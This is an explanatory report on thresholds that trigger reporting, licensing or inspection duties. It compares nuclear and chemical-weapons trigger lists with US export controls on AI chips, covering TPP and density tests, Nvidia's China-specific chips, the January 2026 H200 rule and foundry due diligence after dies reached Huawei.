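# Thresholds that trigger reporting or verification in AI chip and cloud supply chains

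## What a trigger list is and how AI hardware reaches its users

A trigger list is a list of items whose supply sets off a legal duty. The supplier may have to report the sale, apply for a licence, or ensure the buyer accepts inspections. The term comes from nuclear export control, where governments have used such lists since 1974. The treaty that bans chemical weapons has a comparable system based on quantities. Since 2022 the United States has applied a similar idea to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that proposed rules would also restrict cloud services that give the same buyers equivalent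 computing power over a network.

The trigger is the condition that sets off the duty. Most of the questions about triggers in chip rules (what to list and how to count it) came up decades earlier with uranium, heavy water and the ingredients of nerve gas.

### The nuclear lists

Article III.2 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968, in the text published by the UN disarmament office UNODA, bars parties from supplying certain goods to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved. Safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that such material stays in peaceful use. The goods include nuclear material, such as uranium and plutonium, and any equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing plutonium or enriched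 uranium.

The treaty contains no list of that equipment. Between 1971 and 1974, a group of 15 states met informally in Vienna to draw one up, according to a working paper in United Nations records (2015). Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings, and the Zangger Committee is still named after him. *Zangger Committee (ZAC)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates the first list to September 1974 and gives the conditions of supply. The buyer's government must promise not to use the goods in an explosive, accept IAEA safeguards, and require the same terms of anyone to whom it re-exports them. The committee's decisions are not legally binding. Each government declares to the others that it will follow the list and then applies it through its own legislation. Once a year, the members exchange confidential reports on exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.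 Thirty-nine governments, including China, Russia and the United States, support the current version, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025).

Whether a trigger list covers an item depends mostly on whether the item is "especially designed or prepared." The US Department of Energy acknowledges in *Especially Designed or Prepared (EDP)*, a short aid for staff who handle such equipment, that the phrase has no clear, concise definition. The aid gives examples instead. If a workshop modifies an ordinary catalogue valve to fit a uranium enrichment plant, the valve now counts, because the changes make it useful only there. A trash can designed to fit an odd corner of a reactor building does not count, because it plays no part in handling fissile material. The published entries are only illustrations, so equipment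 that performs a listed function may count even if no entry describes it. Governments also keep some items off the published list for secrecy. Exporters therefore often need to know what a part is for, because measuring it may not show whether it counts.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which has 48 member countries by the Department's count, publishes its own trigger list. Many of the entries match the Zangger list, but the condition of supply is stricter. Under the NSG's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), the recipient must normally have an IAEA agreement that covers all its present and future nuclear material, not just what the supplier sends. The NSG list also covers technology and software for the listed items. According to a general note, the transfer of component parts should not defeat the controls, but governments are still looking for a workable definition of a component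 part.

The NSG lists goods with ordinary industrial uses separately, in its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). AI chips have more in common with these dual-use goods than with the modified valve, because the same chip can train a model for a weapons laboratory or run a shopping assistant without alteration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes the US chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime and proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" as the counterpart of the NPT. The comparison holds for the suppliers, which are few in both industries, but it is weaker for the goods. A chip rule cannot rely much on special design to identify what it covers, so it needs a numerical threshold.

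Some nuclear entries also set numerical thresholds. Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen, and certain reactors use heavy water, which contains it, to slow neutrons. The current Zangger entry covers deuterium and its compounds for use in a reactor once exports to any one country exceed 200 kg of deuterium atoms in a calendar year. The November 2025 amendment clarified that the entry does not cover exports for other purposes.

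That choice of period lets a buyer take 200 kg in December and another 200 kg in January, getting 400 kg within a few weeks without ever exceeding the limit. A rolling period would prevent this, and at least one entry used to have one. An older text that the IAEA circulated covered zirconium tubes for reactors in amounts above 500 kg per country "in any period of 12 months". By the time of the IAEA's *Communication of 24 January 2017 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2017), the members had cut the zirconium figure to 10 kg and dropped the period. The deuterium entry also leaves open whether shipments from two different supplier countries count together.

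The UK government's *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'* requires an exporter's application to name a contact at the end-user, describe the intended use completely and break the goods down by country of origin. British officials then seek formal assurances from the recipient's government, and they advise most exporters to allow four months for this. They do not normally accept exports to stockists, dealers who hold goods for later resale. The guidance does not explain why, but presumably it is because a stockist cannot yet name the final user.

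### A lower line for declarations, a higher one for inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has to cope with substances that ordinary industry also makes. It sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules, roughly by commercial use and by relevance to chemical warfare, as guidance from the UK government (2016) explains. For the middle group, Schedule 2, the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets two thresholds for each class of chemical:

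| Schedule 2 chemical | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Part A, all others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

The factor of ten generally applies across the convention, according to *Thresholds*, a page by the NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

The counting rule is stricter than the one for deuterium. A site is covered if a plant there made, processed or consumed more than the threshold quantity in any of the past three calendar years, or if its operator expects it to do so in the next. An operator therefore cannot drop out by keeping a plant idle for a year. Governments must submit the forecasts at least 60 days before the year begins and report any later addition at least five days before the activity starts, so inspectors can learn of production before it happens.

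A declaration lists the site's address, each plant's capacity, the quantities and their purposes, and the countries that received direct exports. If a site is above the higher threshold, inspectors may visit up to twice a year under this procedure, with 48 hours' notice. They may stay for up to 96 hours, or longer if both sides agree. They read records and take samples, mainly to confirm that the declaration is accurate.

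The obvious reason to set a lower threshold for declarations and a higher one for inspections is that declarations cost less. Having two thresholds also makes it harder to hide a plant's expansion past the higher one, because the owner of a plant at half the inspection quantity has already told the authorities where it is and what it makes. But routine inspections cover only declared sites. If the owner never declares a plant, the remaining option is Article IX of the convention, under which one state can demand an inspection in another.

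### The parts of a trigger

Rules in both systems have the same parts. Each rule names an item, a way to measure it and a threshold. It specifies what to add together and over what period. It relies on a gatekeeper, usually a supplier, to notice when someone crosses the threshold. Crossing it creates a duty, and there is a consequence for neglecting that duty.

| Part | Deuterium, Zangger list | Schedule 2, part A, no asterisk |
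|---|---|---|
| Item | Deuterium and its compounds, for reactor use | Chemicals on a fixed list |
| Measure | Weight of deuterium atoms | Weight of the chemical |
| Number | 200 kg | 100 kg, then 1 tonne |
| What to add together | Exports to one country in one calendar year | A plant's yearly activity, for any of the past three years or the next |
| Gatekeeper | The exporter and the licensing authority | The plant's operator and its government |
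| Duty | Obtain assurances and safeguards before supply | Declare; above 1 tonne, admit inspectors |
| Consequence | Refusal of the licence; prosecution for export without one | Penalties under national law; a possible Article IX inspection |

The gatekeeper row includes both parties that report on others and parties that report on themselves. A nuclear exporter reports on the buyer, while a chemical plant's operator reports on itself. AI rules can use either approach, but a cloud company reporting on a customer has quite different reasons to be candid from a developer reporting its own training run.

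A trigger is also not a ban. A firm may sell 300 kg of deuterium for a reactor if the recipient's government accepts the conditions. Schedule 1 of the chemical convention, which covers the chemicals most closely linked to weapons, is stricter. No party may transfer them to a state outside the convention, and the amount that a party acquires for permitted purposes may not exceed 1 tonne at any time, as the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* sets out. The 1-tonne threshold in Schedule 2, by contrast, triggers an inspection. Many rules combine triggers and bans. Schedule 2, for instance, also bans transfers to states outside the convention. A licence requirement becomes a ban in practice if the authority refuses every application.

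### From the designer to the weights file

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has no chip factory of its own. Its engineers design products such as the H100, a 2022 data-centre chip that is now a common unit of computing capacity. They send each design to TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. A packaging plant then cuts the wafers into pieces, mounts each working piece beside stacks of fast memory and encloses them as one finished chip.

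Server makers put the chips on boards, often eight to a machine, and sell the machines to data-centre operators, sometimes through distributors. An operator links thousands of chips with a fast network. It may use them itself or rent them out. A cloud customer pays for time on the chips without ever possessing them, and may resell some of that time.

If the customer trains a model, the chips spend weeks or months adjusting a very large set of numbers called the model weights, which are saved in a file at the end of the training run. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single solid-state drive. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model.

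The product is therefore a physical object until it reaches the data centre, then a service, and finally a file that anyone with access can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) identifies design, EUV lithography and fabrication as steps that a small number of actors dominate, and Belfield adds wafers, design software and advanced optics to the chokepoints. Further down, the chain widens to include server makers, distributors, cloud companies and their customers.

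Anyone who writes a trigger therefore has to weigh how many firms must cooperate against how much those firms know about the chip's users. A rule at the foundry needs the cooperation of very few firms, but they are furthest from the chip's users. Cloud companies know far more about their users, but a rule that applies to them needs the cooperation of many more firms.

### Operations, speed and total processing performance

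Two easily confused units appear throughout this chain. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic operations a computer performs, for example over a whole training run. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, so the two units differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour.

Thresholds for AI models are measured in FLOP. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most of the treaty proposals they reviewed regulate models above some amount of training compute. They describe such a threshold, in a phrase from Heim and Koessler, as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The unit is clear, but Scholefield and colleagues note a disagreement over whether to count only the main stage of training or also later refinement and use.

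Thresholds for hardware are set in operations per second. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At that speed, one chip would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips would need just under 12 days, or about a month at 40% of full speed, which is closer to what large training runs achieve. A cluster half the size could perform the same number of operations in twice the time. A limit on hardware speed therefore limits the size of a training run only if there is also a limit on time.

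For chips, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800. Chips run faster at lower precision, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. On 8-bit numbers, the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice as many, but the result is nearly the same, at 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The highest result across bit lengths is the one that counts.

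Two mistakes can each double a chip's calculated TPP. One is doubling the figure of 989 trillion. The regulation's formula doubles the number of multiply-accumulate steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, because the industry treats each step as two operations, but the 989 trillion already includes that doubling. The other mistake is using the speeds Nvidia advertises for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Those speeds are twice as high, and TPP excludes them.

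Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of many chips, so a thousand H100s have about 15.8 million. Writers on the subject often divide aggregate TPP by the H100's own TPP to express it in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 reaches 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, or about a third of an H100's. Because TPP is based on peak speeds, two clusters with equal aggregate TPP can differ a good deal in useful output if one has slower memory or a slower network.

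### Five tests for a listed item

A trigger is only as effective as the supplier's ability to enforce it. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is practical to govern, which also serve as tests of that ability.

*Can others detect it?* Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power, which is hard to conceal. This applies to clusters and is of little use for detecting a single server being shipped in a crate.

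Sastry and colleagues say that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That seems right for a chip's peak speed, which is listed on the data sheet and which a buyer can test. The number of operations in a particular training run is harder to verify, because the evidence is in the records of the developer and the data-centre operator. An outsider has to trust those records or find some way to check them.

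A supplier can keep a chip from a buyer by declining to ship it. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold, so any rule that lists a weights file is harder to enforce.

*Do only a few suppliers make the item?* If so, a regulator can deal with each of them, and a refused buyer has nowhere else to go. If there are hundreds, a refused buyer can turn to the least careful one.

The last test, which is not on their list, is whether the supplier can see the final user. The US chip controls depend on this ability. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they rely on someone being able to verify the end user after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted buyer from getting the same computing power through the cloud or from a larger number of weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The paper concludes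 that hardware mechanisms have to fill the gap, which may go too far, since nuclear trade fills a similar gap with inspectors and formal assurances from the recipient's government.

The final user is harder to identify for chips than for reactor parts. British officials generally treat the end-user as the last party to receive an item in the same state as when it left the country. Under that definition, the end-user of a bare chip would be the server maker that solders it to a board, and the end-user of a finished server would be the data-centre operator. A cloud customer would not appear on either export licence application because it receives no goods.

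## Performance lines for individual chips

The US Commerce Control List covers goods that may need an export licence. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security created both entries in October 2022 with its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It rewrote the chip entry a year later, and the current test for chips dates from that revision.

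### Two ways onto the list

Under the revision, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), paragraph 3A090.a covers a chip that meets either of two conditions. One is a TPP of 4,800 or more. The other is a TPP of 1,600 or more combined with a performance density of 5.92 or more, where

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon, without its packaging or separate memory. The area includes any circuits the maker has switched off. It excludes dies made on old processes with flat transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding the cheapest silicon.

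The entry covers the H100 under the first condition alone, since its TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia's L4, a small card for running models, performs about 242 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 242 × 8 = 1,936, well below the threshold. But its die measures only about 294 mm², so its density is 1,936 ÷ 294, or about 6.6, and the entry covers it too.

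BIS added density to stop buyers from assembling many small data-centre chips that together equal a restricted one. If a designer split the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under the main line, but all four would still need a licence because their density would remain 19.4. If the designer split it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of about 1,580 and fall outside the entry. The buyer would then have to package, power and connect ten times as many chips, which is a real burden, though perhaps an acceptable one for a buyer with no alternative.

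Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker data-centre chips. It applies at a TPP of 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 up to 5.92, or at a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 up to 5.92. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a developer with enough money could still train large AI systems on such chips. The 2023 rule let exporters sell them without a full licence. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the exporter had to notify BIS before the first shipment and wait 25 calendar days while government agencies decided whether to object. The arrangement resembles the two thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals, with a notice for the lesser item and a stricter check for the greater one. It gave officials less information after the first shipment, because later shipments under the same purchase order and resales inside China needed no second notice.

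### Computers, gaming cards and destinations

Entry 4A090 stops exporters from avoiding the chip entry by shipping the chip inside a computer. BIS refused one company's request to exempt machines that contain only a single listed chip, because exporters could have used them to get around the chip control. The entry covers only general-purpose computers, so it excludes routers, network switches and DNA sequencers, whatever chips they contain. BIS also added matching paragraphs to nine other entries so that a computer classified elsewhere, for instance because it has encryption functions, would still be controlled.

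In December 2024, BIS set a separate threshold for high-bandwidth memory in a new paragraph, 3A090.c, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor.

Entry 3A090 treats gaming cards more leniently. It does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. The L4 would therefore have been exempt if Nvidia had sold the same chip only to gamers. This exemption adds a test of purpose to a numerical rule, much like the phrase "especially designed or prepared" in the nuclear lists.

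Whether a listed chip needs a licence also depends on its destination and who owns the buyer. A company from a restricted country needs a licence wherever the company is located, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Remote Access Rule. According to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same rule restored the licence requirement for countries in three groups that the US considers security concerns and extended it to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

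### From the A800 to the H20

To meet the original test of October 2022, a chip had to reach 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions.

Nvidia did not reduce the chips' computing performance but slowed the connections between them. The A800 was an A100 with its link to neighbouring chips cut from 600 GB/s to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with its link cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Both were legal to sell in China without a licence.

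A slower link between chips slows training somewhat, because thousands of chips training one model exchange partial results constantly, and a chip that is waiting for data does no useful work. But engineers can reorganise the training so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while other calculations run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s. The 2022 line forced buyers to do some extra engineering but denied them little of the computing power that BIS meant to withhold.

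The 2023 revision removed link speed as a test, as The National Law Review (2023) notes. In one reply to public comments in the same document, BIS says it kept the parameter, but the entry's new wording contains no such test. BIS explained that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 line that were nearly as good for training. It also replaced the old speed measure because commenters had pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". Speed alone was now enough to require a licence, so the A800 and H800 both needed one.

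Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, used a die of the same size as the H100's with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9, just below the 3A090.b lines of 2,400 and 3.2. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside 3A090.b only if its density is below 3.2, which requires a die of more than about 750 mm². Nvidia already had one of 814 mm², and because disabled circuits count towards the area, it could lower the density without designing a new die.

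| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | Free | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Free | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 1,936 | 6.6 | No dedicated link | 300 | Free | 3A090.a |
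| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Free | Free |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read from and write to its memory. The H20 has more of it than the H100 (see the memory column), which explains why the US government restricted its sale to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or the combination. Intel's notice to its Chinese customers gave figures of 1,400 GB/s for memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s for input and output, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together.

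The government made this demand in letters to individual companies, without amending entry 3A090. A letter takes effect at once, so a designer has no time to develop a chip that falls just under the threshold. But it binds only the company that receives it, and other sellers may not know the thresholds. The demand soon stopped acting as a ban, because by August 2025 the government had begun to grant H20 licences, after Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue.

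### The H200 rule of January 2026

The H200 is an H100 processor with larger and faster memory. It has the same TPP, about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. BIS put the policy into a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January.

The listing line stayed at 4,800, so the H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now considers each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Applications for chips that reach either figure face a presumption of denial. These limits follow the products on sale in 2025 quite closely. The rule names AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, as another chip that qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits.

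The more lenient review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. H200s sent directly from Taiwan, or to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country, face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States before they can go to China. This route allows independent testing on American soil. It also makes the chips liable to a 25% import tariff, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report.

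The applicant has to supply nine certifications or sets of information. Most of the evidence behind them would have to come from someone else:

| What the applicant must show | Who would have the evidence |
|---|---|
| US sales of the chip to date, and its specifications | The chip's designer |
| No delay to US orders, and no diversion of foundry capacity from US users | The designer and the foundry |
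| Exports to China and Macau of no more than 50% of US shipments, by aggregate TPP | The designer |
| No military, weapons or blacklisted users, including remote ones | The Chinese buyer |
| The buyer's KYC procedures against prohibited remote access | The buyer |
| A list of intended cloud users in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places | The buyer |
| No transfer of model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, and no remote access by prohibited parties to algorithms trained on them | The buyer and its cloud customers |
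| Physical security at the site | The buyer |
| A test of every shipment | The laboratory |

BIS promises to check relevant parts of these statements routinely, by any method it considers appropriate. It can compare sales figures with Nvidia's accounts, but the buyer's list of cloud users is harder to check because American officials cannot inspect data centres in China at will.

The testing provision requires a laboratory that is headquartered in the United States, does the work there, has no controlling owner from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and earns nothing from the export except its fee. The laboratory must confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the application claims. It may choose a representative sample instead of testing every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then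 loses access to the lenient review until it finds another laboratory.

Independent testing guards against a seller shipping chips that are faster than declared, or that a software change could restore to higher performance. That risk is narrow when the goods are standard H200s from a listed company. The larger risk is who will use the chips, which the tests don't check. Still, no earlier chip rule in this sequence required an independent check of the data sheet.

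The 50% cap is based on US shipments of the same product from its commercial launch to the date of the application, so the permitted total grows as American customers buy more. According to the rule's summary, only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared can qualify. The amended regulation does not repeat that condition, but the cap has a similar effect, because a chip designed solely for China would have no US sales and therefore a cap of zero. Nvidia could not respond to the rule with another chip like the H20 unless American customers wanted to buy it too.

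### What Nvidia has shipped

US officials approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July 2026, even though more buyers held licences. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after China's government began granting import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong is outside the mainland, but US export law treats it as part of China.

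By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to the Reuters report carried by Republic World. That is enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Another 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers all licensed Hopper products, and Nvidia did not give a separate one for the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has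 Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

These numbers are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 96,000 H200s, less than a sixth of the reported stock in Hong Kong. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked the Hong Kong chips as sales, or had booked some in other quarters, or the estimate of the stock is wrong. The immediate obstacle to large deliveries in 2026 was the Chinese import control rather than the American export licence. The year offers little evidence of how well the nine certifications work, because so few chips have reached the users they describe.

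### What the numbers miss

TPP measures arithmetic, but the speed of running a language model often depends more on memory bandwidth. The chip has to read essentially all of an ordinary model's weights to produce each word or piece of a word for a single user. An H100, at 3,350 GB/s, can read a 70 GB model (70 billion weights at one byte each) about 48 times a second, and an H20, at 4,000 GB/s, about 57 times. The H20 is therefore nearly a fifth faster at this task, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. This advantage shrinks when a server handles many users at once, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the limit. The H100 is far faster for training. Because TPP leaves out memory, it is the same for the H100 and the H200, although the H200 has over 40% more memory bandwidth.

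The memory limits of 2025 and 2026 address this problem, but they apply to bandwidth, which does not measure how much data the memory can hold. The January rule requires the applicant to declare the capacity of the memory in the package but does not limit it.

Developers have steadily learned to train and run models with shorter numbers, which loosens a fixed TPP line even if nobody redesigns a chip. Because TPP multiplies by bit length, it counts one 16-bit operation as equal to four 4-bit operations. This roughly matches the hardware, but if a model works as well with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, each unit of TPP does four times as much useful work. A chip built for 4-bit arithmetic with the H20's TPP of 2,368 could perform 592 trillion operations a second, about 60% of the H100's rate for 16-bit numbers.

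Packaging makes it harder to decide what one chip is. The B200 consists of two large dies joined in a single package, so the entry treats it as one item and adds their speeds together. Two separate packages on a circuit board are two items, each with half the TPP, even if a very fast link lets them work almost as one. The density test catches most attempts to exploit this boundary, because splitting a package reduces speed and area in the same proportion and leaves density unchanged. However, a designer could lower the density by adding a die that has modern transistors but does little calculation, which would enlarge the area. It is doubtful that anyone would pay for silicon just for this purpose, but the H20 already contains a great deal of unused silicon.

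Gaming cards show the limits of judging one chip at a time. The GeForce RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, which is over the line. Nvidia replaced it in China with the RTX 4090 D, at about 4,700. A thousand of these have the aggregate TPP of about 300 H100s. They are a poor substitute for H100s in training a large model, because each has only 24 GB of memory and no fast link to other cards. These shortcomings matter much less for running small models, or many separate copies of a medium-sized one. Entry 3A090 sets no threshold for total quantity, so the same rule applies to a buyer of ten thousand such cards as to a buyer of one.

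### A line that sellers can read and designers can build to

The best argument for a simple number is that everyone who handles the chip can apply it. A distributor in Frankfurt or a freight company with a data sheet should reach the same answer as Nvidia's lawyers, without knowing anything about AI. The 2022 rule was harder to apply. In their comments on it, exporters disagreed about how to calculate the speed and objected to a clause that covered any item elsewhere on the list with similar performance, which some thought might be impossible to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its replies that it had considered writing a practical manual but decided to simplify the calculation instead.

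The argument against performance lines is that designers can build chips that fall just below them, as they did with the A800, the H800, the H20 and the RTX 4090 D. Designers can see where the line is as easily as distributors can, and they have a strong commercial reason not to cross it. They can also adapt faster than the rules, since disabling part of an existing chip takes months, while revising a rule may take a year.

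But a rule can work even when a chip is built exactly to its line. If BIS has measured the right thing, it was willing to see that chip sold. For BIS, the H800 was a failure because buyers could work around its slower links. The H20 was at least a partial success because Nvidia had to give up 85% of the H100's arithmetic performance, which made the chip much worse for training, the use that BIS had described in 2023. The H20 looked like a loophole two years later because running models had become more important, and the line had never measured how well a chip could do that.

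Adding measures closes gaps but makes the rules more complex. Memory bandwidth is worth adding because it is also on the data sheet and any laboratory can test it. Purpose is a worse criterion, since under "designed or marketed for data centres" a chip's legal status can change with its marketing. The January rule's requirement of real American sales may be the most useful addition, because it removes much of the profit from redesigning a chip without requiring regulators to predict the next redesign.

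### Chips and the five tests

Chips are the easiest to measure because peak speed, die area and memory bandwidth are physical properties that the seller knows and an outsider can check. Suppliers can also withhold chips. The letters of April 2025 halted H20 sales almost immediately, and Nvidia had to write down billions of dollars' worth of stock and orders.

The leading chips on the open market come from few suppliers. Nvidia and AMD design them, and TSMC makes them. But Chinese buyers who are refused these chips can now turn to domestic ones. James describes domestic chips as cornering the Chinese market by August 2026, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it considers domestic chips good enough to protect. The US can still use a performance line to control who gets the fastest chips, but has less power to keep buyers from getting adequate ones.

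Chips are hard to detect in transit. An inspector who opens a crate can identify them, but someone first has to know which crate to open.

Chip performance lines do worst on the last test, identifying the final user. Each seller along the chain can use the line to classify the chip, but not to find out who will eventually use it. The January rule is meant to fill this gap by requiring the exporter to collect names and procedures from the Chinese buyer, so the exporter ends up vouching for cloud customers it has never dealt with.

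## Checks at the foundry and the packaging plant

A government can require a check before a chip is made, at one of the few foundries able to make it. The performance thresholds in entry 3A090 are hard to apply at this stage because they are based on the speed of the finished chip, and foundries often ship uncut wafers that another company will turn into packaged chips. US law can cover such a shipment even when it goes from Taiwan to Malaysia, because the foundry relies on American tools and software.

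### What the foundry knows

The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and how large each die is, but much less about what the die will do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's foundry due-diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains why. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and a chip's speed can be hard to work out even with the file open. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may not know whether the die will be packaged alone, with a second die or with high-bandwidth memory.

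Until 2025, foundries screened orders for warning signs. Guidance from October 2023 required them to investigate, as a "red flag", any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packager build it into a faster product. The guidance did not cover such orders, so the foundry had little information beyond the customer's word.

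### The dies that reached Huawei

US rules cut the Chinese technology company Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Sophgo was affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines and a large buyer of chips, which may be why a bulk order did not look odd.

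Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim of RAND, a research organisation, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two such dies, so two million would be enough for a million processors. Analysts estimate that each die measures about 665 mm², which means a wafer holds about 80, so TSMC would have needed at least 25,000 wafers to make two million.

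Nobody at the foundry caught this before the dies left. The evidence came later, from a finished product. In November 2024 BIS ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it issued the foundry rule and added Sophgo to the Entity List, its list of companies that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods.

### A presumption against the chip

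The rule covers any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in all leading chips. A foundry or packager that wants to ship one must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Unless the company can rebut the presumption, it has to follow the licence rules for such chips, which the 2025 rule applied worldwide. The presumption binds only foundries and packagers, so a distributor still classifies the finished chip by its actual performance.

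The 2025 rule offered three ways to rebut the presumption. Only a designer that BIS had approved, or that qualified as "authorised", could do so with a data sheet showing that the chip's TPP and performance density were below the thresholds. If the foundry packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, it could attest that the finished package had fewer transistors than a set limit. An approved packager could make the same attestation.

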